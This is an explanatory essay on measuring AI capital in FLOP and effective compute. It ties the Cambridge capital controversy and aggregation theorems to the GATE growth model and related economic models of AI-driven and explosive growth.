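# Measuring AI Capital in Compute: FLOP and Effective Compute in Growth Models

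## The problem of measuring capital, and compute as a proposed unit

Economic models of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to represent how much AI an economy has. Many measure the stock of AI capital as the number of arithmetic operations that the installed chips can perform in a year, often multiplied by a factor for better algorithms to give "effective compute". For example, GATE, a growth model from the research group Epoch AI, converts investment into effective compute and effective compute into output.

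Measuring AI capital in compute bears on an older dispute over whether capital has a unit of its own. In the 1950s, a group of economists, most of them at Cambridge in England, began to argue that it does not, because an economy's machines are too different to add up except by their prices. Those prices already depend on the rate of profit, which is one of the things economists want the quantity of capital to explain. An arithmetic operation looks like the unit this group thought could not exist, since anyone can count operations without knowing any prices, but whether that is enough depends on what the total is used for.

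### What a production function needs

A production function gives the largest output that a firm or an economy can get from its inputs. The textbook version is Y = F(K, L), where Y is output per year, L is labour (usually in hours) and K is capital. K is an aggregate, a single number that stands for all the economy's different capital inputs, such as lathes, lorries, warehouses and servers. Writing the equation this way requires the strong assumption that two economies with the same K, L and technical knowledge produce the same Y, even if their machines differ.

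Economists also use the production function to explain how income is divided between labour and capital. Under perfect competition, the wage equals the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more hour of work (∂Y/∂L), and the reward to capital equals its marginal product, ∂Y/∂K. This explains the division only if K can be measured without already knowing how output divides between wages and profits. In *Search for a Will-O’-The-Wisp*, a chapter on the origins of the dispute, Harcourt (1972) describes the hope that a single unit for measuring capital could be used both to predict output and to explain incomes.

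Joan Robinson, the Cambridge economist who opened the debate in 1953, complained that teachers told students to measure labour in hours and then hurried them along before they could ask about the unit of K. Labour can be measured in hours and land in acres, but there is no natural unit for adding lathes to lorries. Statisticians therefore multiply the number of each kind of machine by its price and add up the results. Even after correction for inflation, this total is a sum of value and not a physical quantity, a Cambridge argument that Felipe and McCombie (2024) report in *The Aggregate Production Function and Solow’s “Three Denials”*.

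An example with two machines shows why that matters. Suppose both are made by labour alone, machine A with 10 units of labour one year ago and machine B with 8 units three years ago. Whoever paid the wages wants them back, plus the profit the money could have earned since. With a wage of 1 per unit of labour and a yearly rate of profit r, A costs 10(1+r) and B costs 8(1+r)³.

| Rate of profit | Machine A: 10(1+r) | Machine B: 8(1+r)³ |
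| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10.00 | 8.00 |
| 5% | 10.50 | 9.26 |
| 11.8% | 11.18 | 11.18 |
| 20% | 12.00 | 13.82 |

The two costs are equal when (1+r)² = 10/8, or r ≈ 11.8%. The wage does not affect this rate because it multiplies both costs. When r is below 11.8%, an economy that owns A has more capital than one that owns B, and when r is above it, the same economy has less, even though neither machine has changed. Deriving r from ∂Y/∂K therefore requires a value for K, which itself depends on r.

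Defenders of aggregate capital, including Trevor Swan and later Paul Samuelson and Franco Modigliani, replied that this is how simultaneous equations work, since prices, quantities and the rate of profit are determined together and none has to be known first. The reply is correct about market equilibrium, but Harcourt calls it unfair to the critics, and on the narrow issue he seems right. A full equilibrium model can list every type of machine separately, while the aggregate function has only K. If the same plant counts as a different K at each rate of profit, there is no fixed curve of output against capital, and so no slope to calculate.

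### Earlier physical units

Economists tried several physical units to get around this problem. Robinson chose labour time. She valued a piece of equipment at the labour that went into building it, compounded at the ruling rate of profit over the construction period, as in the example above but without the wage. This gives a definite number, but one that still depends on r. Harcourt works through a case from David Champernowne in which one type of equipment takes 22.9 units of labour and a year to build, and allows four workers to produce 12 units of consumer goods per period. With the same workers and output, the same equipment counts as 25.2 units of capital at a profit rate of 10% and 27.5 at 20%.

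Robert Solow, whose growth model made the aggregate production function standard, objected that in production "two identical plants represent two identical plants". Harcourt accepts this for predicting output but rejects it for capital as property. A plant is worth a different amount to its owner in an economy with 10% profits than in one with 20%, and a measure of wealth should reflect that. The dispute was at least partly about whether K meant capital as an input to production or capital as property.

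Champernowne wanted a measure that would serve both uses. He compared two types of equipment only at the rate of profit at which they were equally profitable, then linked these comparisons into a chain. His first and second types were in the ratio 20 to 28 at a 20% rate of profit, and his second and third were in the ratio 25 to 36 at 10%, so the chain for all three is about 20, 28 and 40. Output is then a proper function of labour and the chain index, and where two neighbouring types are in use side by side, the function's slopes match what labour and capital earn. But building the chain requires knowing the rates of profit first. *The Measurement of Capital Aggregates* (Brown 1980) explains that the chain also fails under reswitching, which occurs when a technique that firms abandon as the profit rate rises becomes the cheapest again at a still higher rate. In that case, techniques can't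 be consistently ordered from less to more capital.

Other units removed r by assuming away the variety of capital goods. Robinson wrote of "leets" ("steel" backwards), identical machines that one can count. In 1956, Swan supposed that capital consists of sets of Meccano, the toy construction kit, which owners can rebuild into any machine instantly and at no cost. He also supposed that the relative prices of sets and products never change, so the number of sets can serve as K. Swan openly offered this as a scarecrow to keep Robinson off, and Harcourt remarks that it "proceeds by abolishing the question".

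### Compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step on a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it can perform per second (FLOP/s). *Transformative AI and Compute*, an introductory series on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares a number of operations to a distance, which takes more or less time to cover depending on the vehicle. A chip rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that ran at full speed for a year, about 31.5 million seconds, would perform roughly 3.15 × 10²² FLOP. Adding up such figures for all installed AI chips gives the compute stock, in FLOP per year. This measures the chips' capacity for service over a year, which suits a production function well because annual output depends on what the machines do that year.

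A chip's rated speed is the maximum it can reach. *Transformative AI and Compute* divides a computer into logic, which performs the operations, memory, which stores the numbers, and interconnect, which moves numbers between the two. If the interconnect is too slow, the logic sits idle, and making the logic faster adds nothing. Chips often run below their rated speed for this reason.

AI developers use compute for training and inference. Training sets the numerical weights inside a model by passing data through it many times, and training compute is the number of operations used to create or improve a model. Published figures usually cover only the final training run and leave out earlier trial runs. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A single inference takes a tiny fraction of the operations that training took, but users run inference repeatedly.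 The same hardware can either improve a model through training or produce the model's output through inference.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is the number of FLOP an older reference algorithm needs for each FLOP a current algorithm uses to reach the same performance. If a new training method reaches the accuracy of the old one with a quarter of the operations, algorithmic efficiency is 4, and 10²⁵ physical FLOP count as 4 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP (eFLOP). Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute methods from different dates need to reach the same performance.

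Physical compute, unlike labour time, avoids the problem in the two-machine example. A chip rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has that rating whether the rate of profit is 5% or 20%, so a change in the rate of profit cannot reverse a ranking of chips by FLOP/s as it reversed the ranking of A and B.

The world's machinery could also be added up in tonnes without using prices, but nobody puts tonnage into a production function, because a tonne of lathe and a tonne of anchor chain do not contribute equally to production. Hours of labour have the same weakness, although Robinson accepted them as a natural unit. Felipe and McCombie object that one person's hour is not as productive as another's, so adding up hours is no less problematic than adding up machines. Measuring chips in FLOP is roughly like measuring workers in hours.

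A more favourable comparison comes from Solow's 1955 reply to Robinson, which Brown also uses. If two kinds of electricity-generating equipment matter to the rest of the economy only through the power they supply, generating capacity is a legitimate index of the two together and can go into a production function next to labour. The case for compute is that chips are like generators, in that they produce operations and everything downstream depends only on the number of operations.

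### When unlike inputs can be added

Economists have worked out fairly exactly when an index of this kind exists. Take a production function with two kinds of capital, Y = F(K₁, K₂, L). The aim is to replace K₁ and K₂ by a single index J = g(K₁, K₂) without losing anything, so that Y = G(J, L). Wassily Leontief proved in 1947 that this is possible if and only if the marginal rate of substitution between K₁ and K₂ does not depend on L. That rate is the number of units of K₂ that can replace one unit of K₁ with output unchanged, and it equals the ratio of the two marginal products. In symbols:

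∂/∂L [ (∂F/∂K₁) / (∂F/∂K₂) ] = 0

If there are other inputs besides labour, the rate must not depend on them either. In Brown's example, a firm with 10 units of labour gets 100 units of output from either three units of K₁ and one of K₂ or two of K₁ and three of K₂. If doubling the labour to 20 units raises output to 200 with both combinations, the trade-off between the two kinds of capital is unchanged and the condition holds. Brick and wooden buildings probably meet the condition, but bulldozers and trucks probably don't, because how well one replaces the other depends on how many people work with them. Solow himself thought that real inputs would not often meet the condition even approximately.

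John Hicks based aggregation on market prices instead of technology. A collection of different goods behaves like a single commodity so long as their relative prices stay fixed in the problem at hand. If one unit of K₂ always costs twice as much as one unit of K₁, the quantity can be measured as K₁ + 2K₂, which is the total value divided by the price of K₁. For capital, though, the relevant price is what a firm pays to use a machine for a year. Brown writes this in its simplest form as p(r + δ), where p is the purchase price, r is the rate of profit, and δ is the share of its value that the machine loses annually. The ratio of two machines' annual costs can therefore change with the rate of profit even when their purchase prices don't. Suppose two machines each cost 100, and one loses 5% of its value a year while the other loses 30%. At r = 5% their annual costs are 10 and 35, a ratio of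 3.5. At r = 15% they are 20 and 45, a ratio of 2.25.

Brown still regards fixed relative prices as the most practical basis for adding up capital. He argues that the total is nearly correct when prices move nearly in proportion, whereas small departures from the technological conditions can cause much larger errors.

All of this concerns a single production function, and an economy has many firms. André Nataf showed in 1948 how bad things can get. If one assumes nothing about how firms share out labour and capital, an aggregate function exists only if every firm's output is the sum of a part that depends on its capital alone and a part that depends on its labour alone. Franklin Fisher, an economist at MIT, thought this was the answer to the wrong question, because a production function describes efficient production. He assumed instead that labour goes wherever it adds most to output, while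 each firm's equipment stays where it is. The conditions remained severe. Fisher (1981), in *On the Simultaneous Existence of Full and Partial Capital Aggregates*, restates his best-known theorem: with constant returns to scale and one kind of capital per firm, an aggregate capital stock exists if and only if the firms' production functions all have the form

F(bᵥKᵥ, Lᵥ)

where F is the same function for every firm v and only the number bᵥ differs. One unit of a firm's equipment is worth bᵥ units of some standard equipment, and there can be no other technical difference between firms.

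Fisher (1969), in *The Existence of Aggregate Production Functions*, found that equipment tied to particular firms causes trouble for totals of labour and output as well as capital. In Felipe and McCombie's summary, a labour total exists only if firms do not specialise in the kinds of worker they employ, and an output total only if all firms produce the same basket of goods and differ only in scale. Felipe and Fisher (2003), in *Aggregation in Production Functions*, a survey for applied economists, call the problems "insurmountable". It would be odd to hold compute to a standard that hours of labour and gross domestic product do not meet, but it is still useful to know exactly what one assumes by adding up FLOP.

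Suppose there are N₁ chips of one type and N₂ of another, rated at a₁ and a₂ FLOP/s. Their combined compute is C = a₁N₁ + a₂N₂, and in a model built on compute, output is Y = F(C, L), where L stands for other inputs such as labor. One more chip of the first type raises output by a₁ × ∂F/∂C, and one more of the second type raises it by a₂ × ∂F/∂C. The ratio of these gains is a₁/a₂, regardless of how many workers there are, what the chips are doing or which firm owns them. Adding up FLOP/s therefore assumes a special case in which chips substitute for one another in every use in proportion to their ratings.

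Weighting chips by FLOP satisfies Leontief's condition because the weights are constants and do not depend on anything else. It also satisfies Hicks's condition if chips rent in a competitive market, because nobody would pay four times the rent for three times the work, so rents would be proportional to ratings. It is a narrower version of a form in Fisher's 1981 paper, F(bᵥK₁ + cᵥK₂, Lᵥ), which he describes as the most restrictive case he considers. Fisher lets the weights bᵥ and cᵥ differ from firm to firm, whereas FLOP weights come from the data sheet and are the same for every firm.

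An aggregate of capital need not be a weighted sum. If output is A × K₁ᵃ × K₂ᵇ × Lᶜ, for example, then the product K₁ᵃK₂ᵇ is a valid index of the two kinds of capital, but no weighted sum of them is. So even if a valid index of computing equipment exists, it may not be total FLOP.

The special case would fail if the relative worth of two chips varied from job to job. Suppose chip B has three times the rating of chip A. B replaces three A's on one job, but only one and a half on another, where both chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The number of A's that a B is worth then depends on how much of each job the economy does, which depends on labour and everything else, so no fixed weight is correct. Effective compute adds a similar assumption. It applies one multiplier to the whole total, so better algorithms have to raise the worth of every operation by the same factor, on every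 chip and for every purpose.

Some direct evidence exists on conditions like these, though not for AI chips. Felipe and McCombie describe a 2009 study in which Wilson tested, at the level of firms, whether a single number could represent all of a firm's capital, and strongly rejected the hypothesis. High-tech equipment tended to complement low-tech equipment and to substitute for other high-tech equipment. Some types of capital, especially software, saved labour, while others, such as trucks, did the reverse. The substitution among high-tech equipment is mildly encouraging for compute, because all chips fall into that category. But adding chips up by their ratings requires them to be perfect substitutes at the ratio of those ratings, which is a much stronger condition than the substitution Wilson found.

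A function of total compute could track past output closely even if no true aggregate production function existed. In simulations published in 1971, Fisher constructed economies that he knew had no aggregate production function, and then fitted one anyway. The fitted function worked well whenever labour's share of income happened to be roughly constant.

### Three requirements

Felipe and McCombie stress that two complaints about aggregate capital often get mixed up: that its value depends on the distribution of income, and that the technical conditions for adding it up do not hold. For compute it helps to split the matter three ways. One can require of a unit of AI capital that it be:

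1. Countable without prices. Someone with an inventory of the hardware, and records of its use, could find the total without knowing any price, wage or rate of profit.
2. Sufficient to predict output. With the other inputs held fixed, any two stocks with the same total produce the same output, whatever they consist of.
3. Able to settle value and return. The total, together with the technology, determines what the capital is worth and what rate of profit it earns.

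A unit can meet one of these requirements and fail the others. Tonnage can be counted without knowing prices, but it is useless for predicting output. Champernowne's chain index predicts output, at least where reswitching does not occur, but computing it requires knowing the rates of profit.

Even if a unit of capital could be counted and predicted output perfectly, it could still leave the value of capital undetermined. Suppose FLOP were such a unit, chips lasted forever, and one more unit of computing capacity added 10 units of output a year. Competition would then push its yearly rent to 10. Harcourt notes that the rent on a unit of capital is the rate of profit, r, multiplied by the unit's price, p, so rp = 10. With the same chips, operations and production function, the price could be 100 with a 10% rate of profit or 200 with a 5% rate. Swan removed this ambiguity by assuming that the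 price of a Meccano set never changes. For chips, one has to determine the price or the rate of profit from something other than the count, such as the cost of making more chips or how much people are willing to save.

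## How the GATE model turns investment into effective compute and output

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), by Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), is the fullest growth model built on effective compute. In the model, investment pays for chips and research, which together produce effective compute. Effective compute automates work, automation raises world output, and part of the extra output is reinvested. There are no market prices, and an imaginary planner makes all the decisions. Each year the planner divides world output between consumption and several kinds of investment to make an average household as well off as possible over its lifetime.

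Erdil and colleagues call effective compute a "sufficient statistic" for tracking AI capabilities. This is close to the requirement that two stocks with the same total produce the same output. But in GATE's equations, training and inference affect output in very different ways, and the unit must meet different conditions for each.

### From money to effective compute

Hardware efficiency, H, is the computing capacity that one dollar buys, in FLOP per year per dollar. It starts at 10¹⁸, a figure that comes from the price and speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. Software efficiency, S, is GATE's name for algorithmic efficiency, in eFLOP per FLOP. It starts at 1, which makes the algorithms of early 2025 the reference. Multiplying S by the compute stock, Q, gives effective compute:

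C = Q × S

A dollar buys H FLOP per year of capacity and each FLOP is worth S eFLOP, so one eFLOP per year of capacity costs 1/(H × S) dollars. According to Epoch AI's documentation for the model, H grows at 27.5% a year at the start of the default run and S at 70%. If both rates lasted, the cost would fall tenfold in three years. Research spending drives both rates, with steeply diminishing returns. At the default settings, doubling a research budget raises the growth rate by only about 10%. Growth also slows as H and S approach their ceilings. The default ceiling for S is 10,000 eFLOP per FLOP, which Erdil and colleagues describe as highly speculative.

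The compute stock grows when the planner buys chips and shrinks as chips wear out. If I is yearly spending on chips at list price and δ is the share of the stock lost each year, then dQ/dt = I × H − δQ. Because C is the product of Q and S, it changes when either of them does:

dC/dt = C × (dS/dt)/S − δC + I × H × S

Better software contributes C × (dS/dt)/S. This gain applies to the entire stock, since a new algorithm runs on old chips as well as new ones. Wear removes δC, and newly bought chips add I × H × S. Hardware efficiency, H, appears only in this last term, so better hardware doesn't improve chips already installed.

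To see how much this matters, suppose (with invented numbers) that the world starts the year with 100 units of computing capacity and S = 1. A fifth of the chips wear out during the year, and the planner spends $20 billion on new ones at 2 units per billion dollars. The table compares a year without progress, a year in which hardware is 50% better from the start, and a year in which software becomes 50% better.

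| Progress during the year | Surviving chips | New chips | S | Effective compute at year's end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80 | 40 | 1.0 | 120 |
| Hardware 50% better | 80 | 60 | 1.0 | 140 |
| Software 50% better | 80 | 40 | 1.5 | 180 |

The same percentage improvement adds 20 units if it comes in hardware and 60 if it comes in software. (Putting the starting values into the law of motion for the software case gives 100 + 50 − 20 + 40 = 170 instead of 180. The missing 10 units are the 50% software gain on the 20 units by which the chip stock grew. The equation holds from moment to moment, and picks these up as C and S rise through the year.)

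Better hardware eventually has its full effect, but it takes longer than better software. If spending stays at $20 billion a year and nothing else improves, the stock settles where purchases just replace losses. That level is 200 units with the original chips and 300 with the better ones, the full 50% gain. The delay matters a lot in a model where software efficiency grows by 70% a year. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, knew of no earlier work that had made this distinction for AI and thought it critical.

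It also means that effective compute, C, can grow by half without any new chips, because it multiplies a stock of machines by a stock of knowledge. This makes C an unusual kind of capital, since economists usually think of a capital stock as growing only when somebody builds something.

The price 1/(H × S) holds only for small purchases. New chip factories take around two years to build, so GATE makes rapid expansion expensive. If the chips bought in a year would add a share g to the existing stock, the planner pays

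[(1 + 2g)⁴ − 1] / 8g

times their list price at the default settings. Adding 10% to the stock in a year costs about 1.3 times the list price, adding 50% costs 3.75 times, and doubling the stock costs 10 times. In the example above, the 40 new units have a list price of $20 billion, but the planner would have to pay about $59 billion for them.

### Training compute and the share of tasks that AI can do

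Each year the planner splits effective compute between training and inference. GATE treats all training as one run that never stops, so each year's training compute is added to a running total, C_T.

GATE represents human work as a range of tasks numbered from 0 to 1, in order of how much training compute an AI system needs before it can do them. The share of tasks that AI can do, f, depends on C_T, after a fixed allowance for what extra inference can add to a model's abilities. Below a threshold, f stays at its starting value of 10%. Above it, every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of percentage points, until f reaches 100% at a level that Erdil and colleagues call T. With logarithms to base 10, the rising part of the curve is

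f = 0.1 + 0.9 × [log C_T − (log T − Δ)] / Δ

Δ is the "FLOP gap", the number of tenfold increases in compute between the threshold and full automation. If the gap is small, AI goes from doing little to doing everything over a narrow range of compute.

By default, T is 10³⁶·⁵ eFLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁵, so full automation takes roughly 60 billion times as much. The default gap is 55% of this distance on a logarithmic scale, or about 5.9 tenfold increases. Automation therefore starts to spread at about 10³⁰·⁶ eFLOP, and each further tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points of automation.

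There is little evidence behind these numbers. T comes from a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who reasoned from quantities such as the computation done by the human brain. GATE's users can set it anywhere from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. In their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin wanted more thought behind this curve, and Benzell objected that it is posited without justification. Fradkin tried a gap of 40% instead of 55%, which delayed the start of very fast growth from 2027 to 2028 and also delayed full automation. He found it suspicious that a parameter whose value nobody knows changes the results so much.

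The curve makes the scale of training compute partly a convention, which helps with measurement. If Epoch AI had measured software against older algorithms and every figure in eFLOP came out ten times as large, C_T and T would both rise tenfold and f would stay the same. Even squaring C_T and T, a change that would distort most measures, would leave automation exactly the same at every point if the gap were also doubled. As far as its effect on automation goes, training compute is like a score that ranks AI systems, and the fitted curve gives the score its economic meaning. The score is tied to a real quantity only because each eFLOP used for training is unavailable for inference.

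Moderate errors in measuring training compute therefore have a limited effect on f. If researchers overstate algorithmic efficiency by a factor of two, f is too high by less than 5 percentage points on the rising part of the default curve. Benzell argues that five leading laboratories duplicate each other's work, and would divide all of GATE's training compute by five. This lowers f by only about 11 percentage points.

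### Inference compute and digital workers

Inference compute enters differently. For each task that AI can do, GATE calculates a number of digital workers:

digital workers on a task = inference compute spent on the task / compute needed to match one human worker

Both quantities are in eFLOP per year. The compute needed rises steeply with task difficulty. The easiest tasks need 10¹⁵ eFLOP a year. Epoch AI derives this figure from early programs for recognising characters in images, which used about a million operations per character. The hardest tasks need 10²⁴, roughly 30 times an estimate of what the human brain performs in a year.

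The amount of labour that a given amount of compute can replace therefore depends on the task. With the algorithms of early 2025 (S = 1), a chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s all year could replace about 30 million people at the easiest tasks and about 1,000 at tasks halfway up the range. At the hardest tasks, replacing one person would take 32 such chips.

On any one task, though, the number of digital workers is proportional to inference compute. The scale of effective compute, which was partly a convention for training, is therefore fixed for inference, and squaring the measure would make the formula wrong. If researchers overstate algorithmic efficiency by a factor of two, GATE has twice as many digital workers as it should on every task that AI can do. A fivefold error, which made a difference of 11 percentage points on the training side, changes the size of the digital workforce by a factor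 of five.

GATE can use a single total for inference compute, even though an eFLOP replaces a billion times more labour on some tasks than on others, because the planner can move compute freely between tasks and puts it where it adds most to output. Fisher assumed the same about labour. GATE contains only a quantity of FLOP and no separate types of chip, so it also assumes that chips substitute for one another in proportion to their ratings on every task.

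Benzell and Fradkin praise the digital-worker formula, though they are critical of much else. Golub accepts the arithmetic but objects to Erdil and colleagues' description of AI as turning labour into something an economy can accumulate, like machinery. He points out that a digital worker is only a running copy of a model, which its user can start and stop at will. In his view, the economy accumulates algorithms, software and specialised physical capital.

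The disagreement is partly about wording, since Erdil and colleagues call labour accumulation a metaphor. But Golub's version is better for thinking about capital, because the durable things in GATE are the chips in Q and the knowledge in S and C_T. Digital workers are the service these provide, like the power from Solow's generators.

### From tasks to output

On a task that AI can do, digital and human workers are perfect substitutes, and GATE simply adds them up. On every other task there are only humans. If Eᵢ is the total number of workers on task i, the labour of the whole economy combines into a single quantity E, "effective labour":

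E = (∫₀¹ Eᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ determines how well an abundance of one task makes up for a shortage of another. Its default value is −0.65. A negative value means the tasks are complements, so scarce ones limit the total. In an example from Epoch AI's documentation with ρ = −0.5, unlimited labour on a third of the tasks multiplies the total by only 2.25.

Automation raises effective labour the most when the tasks AI can do have unlimited digital workers and all humans are spread evenly over the rest. Effective labour is then the human workforce multiplied by (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1), where f is the share of tasks AI can do. Under the default settings, the exponent is about −2.54.

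| Share of tasks AI can do | Most that effective labour can be, as a multiple of the human workforce |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 30% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 5.8 |
| 90% | 345 |

These limits help answer a question from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also reviewed the model, about whether including inference compute changes the results. Early in the default run, it changes them very little. The planner starts with 10²⁸ eFLOP per year for inference, enough for more than a trillion digital workers on the first 10% of tasks, compared with a human workforce of 3.6 billion. Effective labour is already at its limit, so more inference compute would barely raise it. Training raises it by extending AI to more tasks.

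This changes later because hard tasks need much more compute. Matching all 3.6 billion human workers at the hardest tasks would take 3.6 × 10³³ eFLOP per year, or 360,000 times the starting amount. An error in the scale of inference compute matters most near full automation, where GATE's predictions are most dramatic.

World output follows from a Cobb-Douglas function, in which each input has a fixed exponent:

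Y = A × E^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

A is the general level of technology, which GATE holds constant, and F is land and other natural resources in fixed supply. By default α is 0.35 and μ is zero, so F has no effect unless the user changes μ. If half of all tasks are automated and unlimited digital workers do them, E is 5.8 times the human workforce. That multiplies output by about 3.1 if K stays the same, and by 5.8 if K grows in proportion to E.

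K is all physical capital other than AI chips, measured in dollars. Its starting value is $450 trillion, which Epoch AI obtained by dividing a year of worldwide saving by a typical depreciation rate. GATE therefore replaces the traditional capital aggregate only for AI chips. It still adds lathes, lorries and warehouses together by value, so all the objections the Cambridge economists raised to such sums apply to K.

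Golub's main criticism of the production side is that ρ stays the same however capable AI becomes. He expects the relation between people and AI to change a great deal over the period the model covers. AI systems that begin by doing routine work for experienced staff could end up supervising or replacing them, and a fixed ρ cannot represent that. Benzell objects that using one ρ for the whole economy also makes every pair of tasks equally substitutable, including trimming a hedge and driving a bus. He advises users to choose a strongly negative value, because the few tasks that are close complements are the ones likely to hold the economy back.

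### What the model predicts

When it launched GATE, Epoch AI (2025) reported that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. In the model's simulations, economic growth rose to between 2 and 20 times its historical average of roughly 3% a year. Even under conservative assumptions about research, the simulated world accumulated enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

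Three months later, in *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) examined how growth changes as automation progresses. In the default run, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, which they call explosive, requires AI to be able to do 50–70% of tasks. They had expected the tasks left to humans to hold growth back for longer.

The limits on effective labour may explain why they did not. As f rises from 10% to 30%, the limit rises from 1.3 to 2.5 times the human workforce, which raises output by about half even if K does not change. On the default curve, this rise in f takes roughly a twentyfold increase in training compute. If the planner manages that in two or three years, output grows by 15–23% a year.

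The planner can move so fast because it invests so much in AI. Potlogea and Ho put the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, close to a quarter of world output. They explain that workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, and that AI would capture much of this after full automation. A planner who knows full automation will come would therefore spend very large sums to reach it sooner.

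GATE's default run has world output growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Epoch AI recommends the model for its general dynamics, not its numbers. Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20% that year at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper barely changed their estimate. Benzell also found that the most pessimistic settings he could enter still produced 10% growth by 2030. He argued that a useful model should at least allow for the possibility that AI does not transform growth.

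Epoch AI added three optional assumptions to GATE that slow growth: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers cannot change tasks. With all three included, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

Greenblatt, by contrast, thinks the model's scenarios are too slow. He argues that its assumptions amount to ignoring superhuman AI, which could speed up research or find quicker ways to build chip factories. GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than his median scenario.

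The planner's optimism partly explains the unrealistic speed, but the treatment of K probably contributes too. Epoch AI acknowledges in its launch post that software would need additional equipment, such as robots, to take over many human tasks. In GATE, however, a digital worker can do physical work with whatever capital exists, because K is only a dollar amount. Benzell thinks full automation would mean replacing most of today's capital with a completely different kind, and Fradkin compares this to replacing petrol cars with electric ones, which is far from finished.

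K therefore fails Leontief's condition. A robot is worth far more relative to an office building when digital workers are plentiful than when there is no software to control it. As effective compute grows, the relative values of the capital goods in K change, so a fixed sum of dollars represents them less and less accurately.

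## Compute in other growth models and the case for explosive growth

GATE measures AI chips in operations and all other capital in dollars. Other economists divide capital differently, and one model labeled "compute-centric" contains very little compute. The most striking prediction in this literature is explosive growth, of 30% a year or more. That prediction depends less on how a model divides capital than on the cost of enough computing power to do one person's work.

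### What other models count

The model most similar to GATE is the takeoff model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Like GATE, it measures training and inference in effective compute, and other capital in dollars. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* uses both models as benchmarks for its scenario of extreme change.

Compute plays a much smaller role in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do every task humans can. They rank tasks by the number of FLOP a machine needs to perform them, and assume that machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises exponentially. The model uses FLOP only to determine which tasks machines can do. Capital is a single stock measured in units of output, and one unit of it replaces one unit of labour at every task below the threshold, however many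 FLOP the task requires.

Once machines can do every task, the simulated economy grows at 18% a year, a rate that doesn't depend on the number of computing operations. Each unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year. Subtracting 0.1 for depreciation and 0.04 for households' impatience leaves 0.36. Dividing that by 2, the parameter for households' dislike of uneven consumption, gives 0.18.

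In an extension, Korinek and Suh treat compute as capital that is useful only for newly automated tasks. It earns very high returns while it is scarce, but these fall as firms build more, until compute is "just another form of capital". The chips perform the same operations throughout, so a FLOP count alone can't measure their returns.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, goes to the other extreme and measures even people in operations per second. If it takes 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to replicate someone's skill, that person counts as 10¹⁶ FLOP/s of compute. Once AI does all the work that growth depends on, and if no other work exists, output is

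Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the world's computing capacity, H is the compute equivalent of all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Chips and people now share a unit, and nobody needed a price to add them up. But some work is physical, and for this Restrepo reinterprets Q as a bundle of computing resources and energy. Adding operations to joules takes weights, which is the old problem again.

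In Restrepo's economy, output eventually grows at the same rate as compute, but that could take a long time. He cites an estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s for the world's computing capacity in early 2023, and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a human brain. Even at the low end, the brains of the 3.6 billion workers in GATE total 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s, 36,000 times the capacity of the chips. Until the chips' capacity, Q, gets near the workers', H, doubling Q adds very little to the combined total.

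Several models from 2026 measure AI capital in money throughout. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) adds AI capital to physical capital and gives each its own depreciation rate. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) sets the effective workforce at 1 + γK, where K is the capital that replaces labour and γ is the number of workers that one unit of it replaces.

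Rice (2026), in *The macroeconomics of AI capacity*, separates AI hardware from conventional capital because it becomes obsolete much faster. After a disturbance, AI capacity gets halfway back to its normal level in about seven quarters, while conventional capital takes roughly a decade to adjust. Owners have to spend heavily just to maintain their stock of compute. Modest changes in gross spending can therefore cause large swings in measured AI investment while the stock barely changes, so investment in dollars is a poor guide to the amount of compute. In Rice's baseline, cutting quarterly depreciation by two percentage points also raises household welfare by as much as 0.36% more consumption would.

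Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, compare a compute-based production function with historical data. Its output is AI research, measured by papers, patents and benchmark scores, and its inputs are the number of researchers and a stock of computers in FLOP/s. To build the stock, they convert each year's American spending on computing into FLOP/s at that year's price and subtract depreciation. They consider this more defensible than measuring capital in money. The exponent on compute is 0.2, so when compute doubles every two years, it doubles research output only every ten years. Papers and patents have doubled about every ten years, but benchmark scores have doubled every two and a half to three.

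Douglas and Verstyuk infer the exponent from payroll spending rather than from these data. Research organisations spend about 80% of their value added on payroll, and under perfect competition an input's share of income equals its exponent, which leaves 0.2 for capital. The weight given to a FLOP therefore depends on a share of dollars that covers buildings and profits as well as computers. Douglas and Verstyuk also assume that AI research uses a constant fraction of all computing, but they doubt this because Nvidia's revenue rose from 1% of American investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18% in 2022.

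An exponent of 0.2 describes computers as tools for human researchers, whereas the argument for explosive growth starts by assuming that computers replace those researchers. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the simplest version of the argument, using FLOP only to calculate the price of a digital worker.

| Model | In physical units | In money or units of output |
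| --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson | Training and inference compute | Other capital |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Number of digital workers | Price of a digital worker; other capital |
| Korinek and Suh | Difficulty of tasks | All capital, including chips |
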